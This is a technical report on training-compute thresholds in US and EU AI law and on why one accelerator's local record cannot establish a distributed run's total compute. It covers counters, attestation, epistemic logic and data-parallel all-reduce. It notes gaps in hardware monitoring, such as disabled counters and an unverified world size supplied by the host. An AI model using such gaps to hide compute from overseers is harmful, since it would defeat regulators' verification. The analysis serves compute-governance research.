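# Why no single chip can know the total compute of a distributed training run

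## What a training-compute threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models need special rules. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Developers with a model above the threshold may have to publish safety plans, report incidents or notify a regulator, which most other developers do not have to do.

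Developers spread a training run of 10^26 operations over thousands of accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic (called "chips" below), and run them for weeks or months. Some proposals for enforcing AI rules would have the chips record or limit how much computation a developer does. How far that can work depends on what information one chip can get about the total, which in turn depends on what the total includes.

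### Weights, batches and gradient steps

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, fragments of a few characters each, which software converts to numbers. Running the model means multiplying input numbers by weights and adding up the products, layer after layer.

Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text samples, often millions of tokens in total. In the forward pass, they run the model on the batch to get probabilities for the next token at every position, then compute the loss, a single number that measures how far those probabilities are from the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly.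 These values make up the gradient. The gradient step then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times.

Learning from a huge body of text in this way is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the weights are adjusted towards those that scored well. All these stages change the same weights. In this report, "training run" means all the training computation that leads to one set of weights, wherever and whenever the developer does it. Statutes sometimes use the phrase more narrowly, to mean pre-training alone.

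A single multiplication or addition is one operation, or FLOP (short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store fractional numbers). FLOP is a count, like kilometres, while FLOP/s (operations per second) is a rate, like kilometres per hour. Professionals do mix them up. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm summary, describes the EU's measure as a cumulative number of operations "per second", but a cumulative number is a count, not a rate. A chip's data sheet gives a rate and a threshold for a model gives a count, so converting one to the other requires the number of chips and the length of time they run.

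### Two ways to reach the total

A developer can count training compute from the model or from the hardware that trains it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act list both methods in an annex, as the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches.

Counting from the model is simplest for a dense transformer. The transformer is the design behind most large language models, and "dense" means that every weight takes part in processing every token. The standard approximation is:

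training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass involves two calculations of the same size. One finds how the loss depends on each layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the previous layer, and the other finds how the loss depends on the layer's weights, which is the gradient. Each takes 2 operations, which brings the total to 6. Updating the weights takes a few more operations per weight, but it happens only once per batch, so with millions of tokens in a batch it adds very little to the total. By this formula, a dense model with 500 billion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens.

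The formula is a rule of thumb. It omits the arithmetic a transformer uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text and becomes significant for very long documents. For models that send each token through only some of their weights, the parameter count should be the number used per token. Reinforcement learning also involves many forward passes to generate answers, which take 2 operations per weight per token and have no backward pass.

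Counting from the machines needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform per second. No chip sustains this rate, because each spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or messages from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into the model's useful arithmetic, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run.

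A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of the data-centre chips Nvidia released in 2022, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% utilisation, or about 1.26 × 10^22 a year. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 7,900 chip-years, or about 145 days on 20,000 chips. The same 20,000 chips would reach 10^25 in about two weeks and 10^27 in about four years.

Each of the 20,000 chips contributes 5 × 10^21 operations to the 145-day run. Even a chip running at peak speed for ten years would perform only about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the 10^26 threshold. The total exists only as a sum over many chips, so a rule that applied only when a single chip reached the threshold would never take effect.

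Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, a dense model released in 2024, to compare both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported about 30.8 million chip-hours of training, on chips with a peak just under 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 15% more. Because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, an error of that size could matter only for a model close to one of them, such as a model estimated at 9 × 10^25.

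Both methods require facts about how the model was trained. The first formula uses the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Anyone with the finished weights can count the parameters but can't determine the number of tokens from them. The second formula requires a full list of the chips and the hours each was used to train this model.

### What the law attaches the number to

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its definition of these thresholds did not mention fine-tuning or other later training.

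California kept the number and the phrase in SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, but expanded which operations count. According to the statutory text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a "frontier model" is a foundation model, meaning a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The threshold therefore applies to the model, and the total covers all the computation that has gone into its weights. The definition does not mention machines. An operation counts once whether a new or old chip performs it, and whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

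SB 53 also counts planned computation. Its definition of "frontier developer" includes a person who has only "initiated the training" of such a model and "intends to use" that much computing power. Part of the total may therefore not have been computed yet, and a counter on a chip can't record that part.

New York's RAISE Act now follows California's definition of a frontier model, but its original test combined computation with money. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version the governor signed in December 2025 required more than 10^26 operations and a minimum cost. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for any one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law instead identifies large developers by annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Davis Polk confirms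 that the final threshold counts the original run as well as later training or fine-tuning. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk, once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of expecting it to, and must document the estimated compute and the estimation method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission uses a lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose at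 all. Its training must have taken more than 10^23 operations, and it must be able to generate language or certain kinds of images or video.

| Legal text | Line | What the number describes | Later training | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, model rule | 10^26 operations | A model | Not mentioned | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US executive order, cluster rule | 10^20 operations per second | A machine | Irrelevant | Revoked in January 2025 |
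| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A model, over all its training | Added | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | A model, over all its training | Added | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A model, over all its training | Added, if the original provider does it | In force |

Adding later training changes what a developer has to keep track of. Suppose that pre-training takes 7 × 10^25 operations and that a long programme of reinforcement learning the following spring takes another 4 × 10^25. Neither stage reaches 10^26. Under the California and New York definitions the model crosses the line anyway, at some moment in the spring, on chips that may have had no part in the first stage. As long as somebody goes on training the weights, the total stays open. (Which supporting activities belong in the sum, such as producing artificial training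 data, is a further question.)

Counting training compute can also involve more than one company. The EU guidelines cover this case most fully. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that anything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model, and its duties then cover only the modification. That company therefore needs to know both its own compute and the original model's. If it cannot find out the original model's compute, the guidelines let it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. California's sentence is less clear. It refers to modifications that "the developer" applies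 to "a preceding foundation model", which could be read to include or exclude a model that another company built.

### Limits on speed

Some rules apply to hardware rather than models. The 2023 order also required reports on any cluster (a set of chips joined by fast links and managed together) with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that rate would take 100,000 of the example chips above. The machines had to be in a single data centre and connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. An inspector could check whether a cluster reached the computing threshold by counting its chips and looking up their peak rate, even with the power off.

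American export controls have applied the same kind of test to single chips. The October 2023 version scored a chip by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800. The example chip, which does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 16,000. The manufacturer knows the score before the chip leaves the factory, and nothing the buyer does with the chip changes the design's rating.

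Hardware has a speed at every moment, but a training total has no value until someone specifies a starting point and which machines contributed. A site can easily exceed one kind of limit and not the other. The 20,000 chips of the earlier example have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the order's cluster threshold, but they still pass 10^26 operations in 145 days if they all work on one model. A cluster five times as large that spends the year answering users' questions adds nothing to any model's training compute. A chip's speed limits how much that chip can have contributed, but it can't be used to determine which model the work went into.

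### The thresholds in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the American states with a known compute threshold set it at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25. (Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).) The dispute in Washington is over where to set a federal threshold. In October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25, which he said Anthropic had written. He warned that it would in time cover far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation on the grounds that advanced AI could enable biological attacks, destroy jobs on a large scale and escape human control. Sacks argued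 that compliance has fixed costs that rich laboratories can absorb and small ones cannot, and that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

That last comparison has looked weaker since 4 December, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and "most" leaves room for the largest models to lie above the line, as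 a commenter on that post noted. Still, a model can evidently be among the best in the world and fall outside the definition of a frontier model in both California and New York. Its developer may well remain covered, since one model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Outside analysts had made these estimates without the developer's records. The article is mainly about a different measure, pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed in November as one basis for common limits among laboratories. Anyone who has the pre-trained model and an agreed body of text can measure loss again. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which the legal totals include, but measuring it does not require reconstructing the history of a run.

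California will have to address that difficulty soon, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, "external verifiability", with the aim of writing definitions that parties other than the developer can check. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also recommends that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training. An outside verifier who arrives in the middle of a run will need a running total of its compute to compare with the 10^26 threshold.

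## What one accelerator can observe and what follows from it

The training hardware is an obvious place to look for a running total of a run's compute, because every operation happens on some chip and chips already measure much of their own activity. Engineers need these measurements to find faults and wasted time.

### What reaches a chip

A data-centre accelerator is controlled by a host, an ordinary computer in the same server that runs the developer's training software. The host sends it small programs called kernels, and most of the arithmetic in training happens in kernels that multiply matrices (grids of numbers). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Nvidia's chips receive their work. Driver software on the host writes commands into a buffer, links the buffer to a queue and sends a signal, called a doorbell, to start execution.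 The data for each launch include the kernel's address, arguments and settings.

These instructions are part of the chip's local view, which is everything the chip can record. Its memory holds some or all of the model's weights, the numbers computed from the current batch, and the gradient. Its links carry packets to and from the host and other chips. It also has a clock and performance counters, which are circuits that count events such as busy cycles or bytes sent. Petrie and Aarne (2025) list much the same sources for a monitoring device, plus the chip's power consumption, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for hardware that could prove facts about its own use.

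A single accelerator cannot observe most of what a compute threshold depends on. A matrix multiplication has the same form whichever model it is for, and the kernel carries no label identifying the model. Packets from other chips contain results but no record of the computation that produced them. The accelerator also cannot observe earlier training, since weights loaded on the first day take up the same amount of memory whether they were produced by one week of training or ten.

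### Counting operations locally

A chip's own work is much easier to measure. Nvidia's chips do most matrix multiplication in dedicated circuits called tensor cores, and one counter gives the fraction of clock cycles in which those circuits are busy. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combine this fraction with the clock speed, since a chip that slows its clock to stay cool completes fewer busy cycles per second. That gives the chip's utilisation, which goes into the hardware-based formula for a single chip:

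operations ≈ tensor-core activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed) × peak rate × time

Nvidia's H100 has a peak rate on 16-bit numbers of 132 processing units × 4,096 operations per cycle each × 1.83 billion cycles per second, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the tensor cores are busy in 45% of cycles and the clock averages 90% of its maximum, the chip does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the same rate as the example chip used earlier.

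The method is fairly accurate. The hardware pads matrices with zeros to fit fixed block sizes, so it does more arithmetic than the mathematics requires, on average 2–3% more for large matrices with convenient dimensions. Pedersen and colleagues tested 500 random matrix multiplications for each chip and number format. The raw utilisation figure was typically 1 or 2 percentage points too high, and correcting for the padding brought the average error on the H100 below 0.6 points.

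A chip's counters can also record its work more accurately than the developer's software does. In one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation while the counters showed 26%. The software's formula had ignored a step that shrinks the data before the main multiplications, which inflated its operation count roughly threefold.

Counter readings lack detail, however. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to its monitoring software, describes them as averages over an interval (one second by default) that do not identify the kernel or instruction responsible. The tensor-core reading also leaves out the number format. An H100 does twice as many operations per busy cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same reading can correspond to two different operation counts. Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect in a run on 6,144 chips. When engineers switched from a mix of formats to 16-bit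 numbers only, the utilisation reading rose, although the chips did about as many operations per second as before.

The instructions supply the missing format. They also make it possible to count operations without counters, because multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 × 10^12 operations, which the example chip completes in under three milliseconds. Adding up all the kernels gives the chip's total. In one family of Nvidia kernels, the block sizes appear in the kernel's name, and Pedersen and colleagues used them to predict the hardware's count, including padding, to within 1,000 operations.

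A finer method counts the executed instructions by type. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small AI devices, used this formula:

operations = 2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions

A fused multiply-add counts as two operations because it performs a multiplication and an addition in one instruction. Tensor-core instruction counts need a further factor, 2,048 in that study, because each instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers.

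Power gives the roughest estimate, but Petrie and Aarne point out that it is hard to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts in a test while doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Each operation then takes about 1.75 × 10^-12 joules, so a meter reading of 1,680 kilowatt-hours over 100 days implies about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The estimate will be wrong if the type of work changes, since a chip can use a lot of power to move data while doing little arithmetic.

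### What attestation proves

An outsider who receives such a count needs a reason to trust the device that produced it. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded, provides part of that reason. Nvidia builds a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip uses it to certify a second key, which signs the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as firmware. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and compares the hashes with reference values.

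According to Nvidia, if everything matches, the result proves that the chip is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. It proves little about what the chip is computing. Version 3.0 of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed items that a verifier can obtain. Most of them record whether a check on a certificate, signature or version succeeded. The others include the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver version and whether debugging is on. One optional item identifies the chip's physical connections to the switches that link it to other chips. No item gives an operation count, the model being trained or the number of chips taking part.

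Attestation can also cover software on the host, including a program that monitors the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the gaps that remain. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas in which a processor runs sensitive programs.) A report on the state at launch does not establish what happens later, because a compromised operating system could alter files after start-up. The report also covers only one deployment, and the same machine may be running another. Small omissions add up. Gloria Z roughly estimates that 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips would amount to 10^24 operations in about 100 days.

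On the H100, Nvidia also disables all performance counters in the mode that activates every confidential-computing protection, because an attacker could use the readings to infer secret data. A separate developer mode turns the counters on but the protections off. A different design could let a chip sign its own operation count, and a regulator might then have good reason to believe the figure, but it would cover only that chip.

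### When a chip knows something

Working out what follows from a local view takes a definition of knowledge that applies to machines. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, developed one for networks of processors that communicate by sending messages. They begin with a processor's local history: its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, in order, and the readings of its clock if it has one. A processor cannot distinguish two situations if its view is the same in both. It knows a statement only if the statement is true in every possible situation that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. In symbols:

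processor i knows φ at (r, t) if φ is true at every (r′, t′) for which v(i, r′, t′) = v(i, r, t)

Here φ is a statement, r is one possible history of the whole system, t is a time, and v(i, r, t) is processor i's view at time t in history r.

Under this definition, a machine knows a fact if its record contains enough information to establish it, so the machine need not have thoughts. If the record lacks that information, no analysis of it can establish the fact. Halpern and Moses illustrate the idea with an older puzzle about two generals who communicate through a messenger who may get lost. After General A sends a message, A has observed the same things whether or not General B has received it. Until a reply arrives, A therefore does not know that the message got through, even if it did.

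A chip does not know that a statement is true if there is another possible situation in which the chip has the same record and the statement is false. What a chip knows therefore depends partly on which situations are possible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses technology that could limit how many accelerators can connect to one another. A reliable limit would rule out larger groups, so a chip would know more. Today's data-centre chips can join groups of tens of thousands.

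### Two runs with the same record

In two hypothetical training runs, every chip does 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^21 operations per chip. The smaller run uses 2,048 chips and totals 7.1 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. The larger run uses 32,768 chips and totals 1.13 × 10^26, which is above both.

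Suppose one chip from each run has the same record: the same kernels in the same order, and the same memory contents, packets and counter readings. At the end, the larger run has passed 10^26 operations and the smaller run has not. Since the same record occurs in both runs, neither chip's record is enough to determine whether its run has passed the threshold.

The assumption of equal records is fairly realistic, because the most common way of spreading a run over many chips gives each one nearly the same work regardless of how many chips are used. The numbers arriving from other chips would differ between two real runs, but a combined result does not show how many contributions went into it. For example, a chip that receives the sum 12 cannot tell whether it came from 5 + 7 or from 3 + 4 + 5.

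Utilisation in real jobs also gives little indication of how many chips they use. Pedersen and colleagues compared 608 training jobs on H100 chips. As measured by the training software, utilisation averaged about 24% for jobs on 64, 512 and 2,944 chips, 35% for those on 1,024 chips, and 14% for those on 5,888 chips.

More accurate instruments would not solve the problem. A 10% error in the local count would change one chip's figure from 3.5 × 10^21 to about 3.8 × 10^21, while the totals of the two runs differ by a factor of 16.

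### A lower bound and no upper bound

Written out chip by chip, a run's training compute is:

total = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

Each c is the number of operations one chip performed, and each a is the fraction of those operations that belonged to this run. A chip with reliable counters can measure its own c. It cannot determine its own a from its instructions, because kernels carry no label for the model. It also cannot observe the other terms, or the total number of terms n, locally.

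If all the chip's work belonged to the run, its count of 3.5 × 10^21 operations is a lower bound on the run's total. That is 0.0035% of 10^26. If the chip spent half its time answering users' questions, the lower bound falls by half. If there is no way to establish that any of its work belonged to the run, the lower bound is zero.

The chip's record puts no upper bound on the run's total compute, because the record could be the same however many other chips took part. It is also the same on day 100 whether the developer stops there or continues training the weights on other machines for a year. The number of chips in the world does imply a ceiling, but that number comes from outside the chip, and the ceiling would be too high to be useful. A million of the example chips would do about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, 35 times the threshold.

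At this rate, it takes 28,936 chips to pass 10^26 operations in 100 days. A chip's own operation count is the same whether or not at least that many took part, so it can't show which side of the threshold the run is on.

### The number supplied by software

When a training job starts, the launch program typically assigns each process a rank, which is its place in a list of all the processes, and a world size, which is the length of that list. The software uses the world size for tasks such as dividing a sum of gradients by the number of contributors. If each chip runs one process and the world size is 32,768, multiplying the world size by the chip's local operation count gives the correct total of 1.13 × 10^26.

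In an honest, well-run job this is a sensible calculation, and a developer can use it to keep its own records. But the integer comes from the host without proof that it is correct, and the chip would perform the division the same way with 2,048 as with 32,768. Because the integer could be wrong, the chip knows, in the sense of Halpern and Moses, only that the host supplied the number 32,768. If every host always supplied the correct number, a false one would be impossible and the chip would know the size of the job. But the developer controls the host, and a regulator who could rely on the developer's word would not need the chip to confirm it. Even a correct world size covers only one job, which may be only part of the run.

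Network traffic can give partial evidence of the size of a group of chips, because some methods of combining numbers split the data into more and smaller pieces as the group grows. However, the group includes only the chips in one exchange, which may be only some of the chips in the run. The packets alone also do not prove which machines sent them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat verifying the amount of compute and verifying which chips are connected as separate tasks. To verify the connections, they suggest encrypted links between components, which could give an outside party evidence of the cluster's make-up.

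### Estimating from the workload

A chip's record can be good evidence of a large training run even if it can't establish the run's total compute. Matrices with more than 10,000 rows and columns suggest a large model. Months of almost uninterrupted use suggest a large budget. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than twelve times the 80 gigabytes of a typical H100, so a chip that holds part of such a model must be working with others. An analyst with access to all this evidence could reasonably conclude that the run was probably large.

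Bayes's rule gives the strength of the bet. The odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of a country's AI chips work in runs of more than 10,000 chips, and that wide matrices and months of full use appear on 90% of those chips and 2% of the rest. Seeing this pattern on a chip then raises the probability that it belongs to a large run from 5% to about 70%.

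The same evidence can't distinguish a run just below the threshold from one just above it. With 26,000 of the example chips, a 100-day run totals 9.0 × 10^25 operations, and with 32,000 it totals 1.1 × 10^26. If wide matrices and full use are equally likely in both runs, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Studying the record more closely helps only if it contains something that differs between the two runs.

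The starting odds also come from outside the chip. Suppose an inspector knows that a country has exactly two runs, one with 2,048 chips and one with 32,768, and picks one of those chips at random. The chip is 16 times as likely to come from the larger run, because that run has 16 times as many chips. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on a list of all the runs and their sizes, which no chip contains.

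Such probabilities could help an inspector choose where to look first, as in Yonadav Shavit's proposal to inspect samples of chips. They are a poor basis for deciding whether a developer has a legal duty that begins at 10^26, because the developers most likely to dispute an estimate are those close to the threshold.

### From one chip to a building

Pooling the records of several chips raises the lower bound. Halpern and Moses call a statement distributed knowledge in a group if it is true in every possible situation that matches all the members' records at once. Two chips that each did 3.5 × 10^21 operations for the same run have distributed knowledge that the total is at least 6.9 × 10^21, although neither chip's records may establish this alone. Somebody still has to combine the records, for instance by attaching a signed "receipt" to each intermediate result, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled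 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes.

The group can be any size. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-proof enclosures around a single chip, several chips in a tray, a whole rack or something larger. The table applies the example figures to groups of increasing size, on the assumption that all their work belongs to one run.

| Group | Lower bound after 100 days | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
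| One chip | 3.5 × 10^21 operations | 0.0035% |
| Server with 8 chips | 2.8 × 10^22 operations | 0.028% |
| Rack with 72 chips | 2.5 × 10^23 operations | 0.25% |
| Building with 16,384 chips | 5.7 × 10^25 operations | 57% |
| Building with 32,768 chips | 1.13 × 10^26 operations | 113% |

The argument about one chip also applies to the server, the rack and the smaller building. Complete records from the 16,384-chip building add up to 5.7 × 10^25 operations, and a second building of the same size would take the run past the threshold. Traffic on the first building's outside links might suggest that another site took part, but it would not show how much computation produced the incoming data. If the second site continued training from the weights only after the first had finished, the first building's training records would be the same as if the run had ended there.

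The 32,768-chip building's own lower bound exceeds 10^26, so its pooled records can establish that the run passed the threshold, provided they also show that the work went into one model. But no group of chips, however large, can establish from its own operation counts that a run stayed below the threshold. That requires a count from every chip that contributed and evidence that no others did.

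## Data parallelism: many copies of the model in one run

If every chip in a run did the same amount of work, the total would be N × c, where c is one chip's operation count and N is the number of chips. Chips do nearly equal work under data parallelism, the most common way to spread training over many chips. The developer sets up many complete copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one a different part of every batch. A chip can measure c, but whether it can find N depends on how the replicas exchange their results.

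### One training step

In the simplest case, each replica fits on one chip. All replicas start the step with identical weights. The software splits the batch into N parts, and each replica independently runs the forward and backward passes on its own part. The resulting gradients differ because each replica processed different text samples.

The chips then perform an all-reduce, a group operation in which they combine their numbers and each receives the combined result. Here they add up the gradients, and dividing by N gives the average:

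average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

Every replica updates its weights with this same average, so all replicas have identical weights again when the next step begins. Apart from small rounding differences, these are the weights a single enormous chip would have reached by processing the whole batch.

### A bigger batch, or smaller shares of the same one

Suppose a model has 2 billion weights and each replica processes 32,768 tokens per step. At 6 operations per weight per token, each replica does 3.9 × 10^14 operations per step, about one second of work for the example chip. With 8 replicas, the step takes 3.1 × 10^15 operations in total. If the developer moves to 1,024 replicas and lets the batch grow in proportion, from about 262,000 tokens to 33.6 million, the total rises to 4.0 × 10^17 operations. Each chip still does 3.9 × 10^14, with the same kernels on matrices of the same shape.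 The runs with 2,048 and 32,768 chips in the earlier example could differ in this way.

The developer could instead keep the batch at 1,048,576 tokens. A step then takes 1.3 × 10^16 operations however many chips share it. Each chip works for about four seconds per step with 8 replicas and about 0.03 seconds with 1,024. The chip's work per step depends on N, but calculating N from it requires the total batch size. A chip that processes 1,024 tokens per step may be one of 1,024 sharing a million tokens or one of 8 sharing 8,192.

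Dividing a fixed batch soon becomes inefficient, because each chip must exchange a full-sized gradient however few tokens it has processed. For the 2-billion-weight model, each chip sends about 8 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.16 seconds over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link, about five times as long as the 0.03 seconds of arithmetic. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that, in one common form of data parallelism, avoidable communication overhead grows relative to useful work as the number of tokens per chip falls. Developers who add replicas therefore have a good reason to enlarge the batch too.

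An early demonstration, *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook, 2017), trained an image classifier on 8 chips in 29 hours and on 256 chips in one hour. Each chip processed 32 images per step in both runs, so the batch grew from 256 images to 8,192. Both runs made 90 passes through the data, so the number of steps fell from about 450,000 to about 14,000 and the total computation stayed the same. If the number of steps had stayed the same instead, the larger run would have used 32 times as much computation.

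Batches cannot grow without limit, but the limit depends on the training method and the task, and researchers have to find it by experiment. If no useful batch ever had more than 8,192 images, a chip that processed 32 of them could calculate that it had at most 255 partners. Goyal and colleagues found that errors began to rise above 8,192 images, but five months later *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) described a run of the same classifier with 32 images on each of 1,024 chips, a batch of 32,768. The classifier reached 74.9% accuracy, only slightly below the 76.3% that Goyal and colleagues had reported with 8,192.

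A chip can also process several small batches in turn and add up their gradients before the all-reduce, a technique called gradient accumulation. Goyal and colleagues used it to imitate very large distributed runs on a single server and got equivalent results. So neither the batch size nor the finished weights determine how many chips did the work.

### How a ring all-reduce works

The simplest way to add up the gradients would be for every chip to send its gradient to every other chip. If a gradient takes up S bytes, each of the N chips would send (N − 1) × S bytes, so traffic per chip would grow with the size of the group. Engineers use methods that need less traffic, and the classic one is the ring.

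In a circle of four chips, A, B, C and D, each chip cuts its gradient into four pieces. A sends its first piece to B. B adds its own first piece and sends the sum to C, which adds its own and sends the result to D. D adds its own and then holds the finished sum for that quarter of the gradient. The other three quarters travel round the circle at the same time, each starting from a different chip, so after three steps every chip holds one finished quarter. In three more steps, the chips pass the finished quarters round until every chip has all four.

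With N chips, each phase takes N − 1 steps, and in each step a chip sends one piece of S/N bytes:

bytes sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S

This is 1.75 S for 8 chips and 1.998 S for 1,024. The table uses the gradient of the 2-billion-weight model, which takes up 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

| Chips in the ring | Sent by each chip | Sends per chip | Size of each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
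| 8 | 1.75 S (7.0 GB) | 14 | 500 MB |
| 64 | 1.969 S (7.9 GB) | 126 | 62.5 MB |
| 1,024 | 1.998 S (8.0 GB) | 2,046 | 3.9 MB |
| 32,768 | 1.9999 S (8.0 GB) | 65,534 | 0.12 MB |

However large the ring is, each chip receives data only from the chip before it and sends only to the chip after it. In *Demystifying NCCL*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found this design in the code of NCCL, the library most Nvidia chips use to communicate during training. The design is consistent with measurements from *Snoopie* (2026), a tool for visualising traffic between chips, which recorded almost equal amounts of data for all the chips in a ring all-reduce.

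In principle, a chip with a perfect byte counter could calculate N from the small gap between its traffic and 2S, but for large groups the result is too sensitive to measurement error to be much use. In a ring of 1,024 chips, a reading 0.1% too low gives N = 506, and one 0.1% too high exceeds 2S, which no value of N would produce. Ordinary overheads are much larger than 0.1%. For example, one of NCCL's protocols adds 8 bytes of signalling to every 120 bytes of data.

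### Traces of the number of participants

Other parts of the record depend much more strongly on N. In a plain ring, the size of each piece is S/N, so a chip that has the size of its gradient can divide it by the size of a piece to get N. This relation often doesn't hold in real software. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL moves data through buffers of fixed size, in portions of at most 512 kibibytes under its protocol for large messages, and repeats the ring procedure until it has covered the gradient. Meta's own version of the library, built for training its Llama 4 models, uses a fixed portion of 8 megabytes in its ring for combining gradients (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*).

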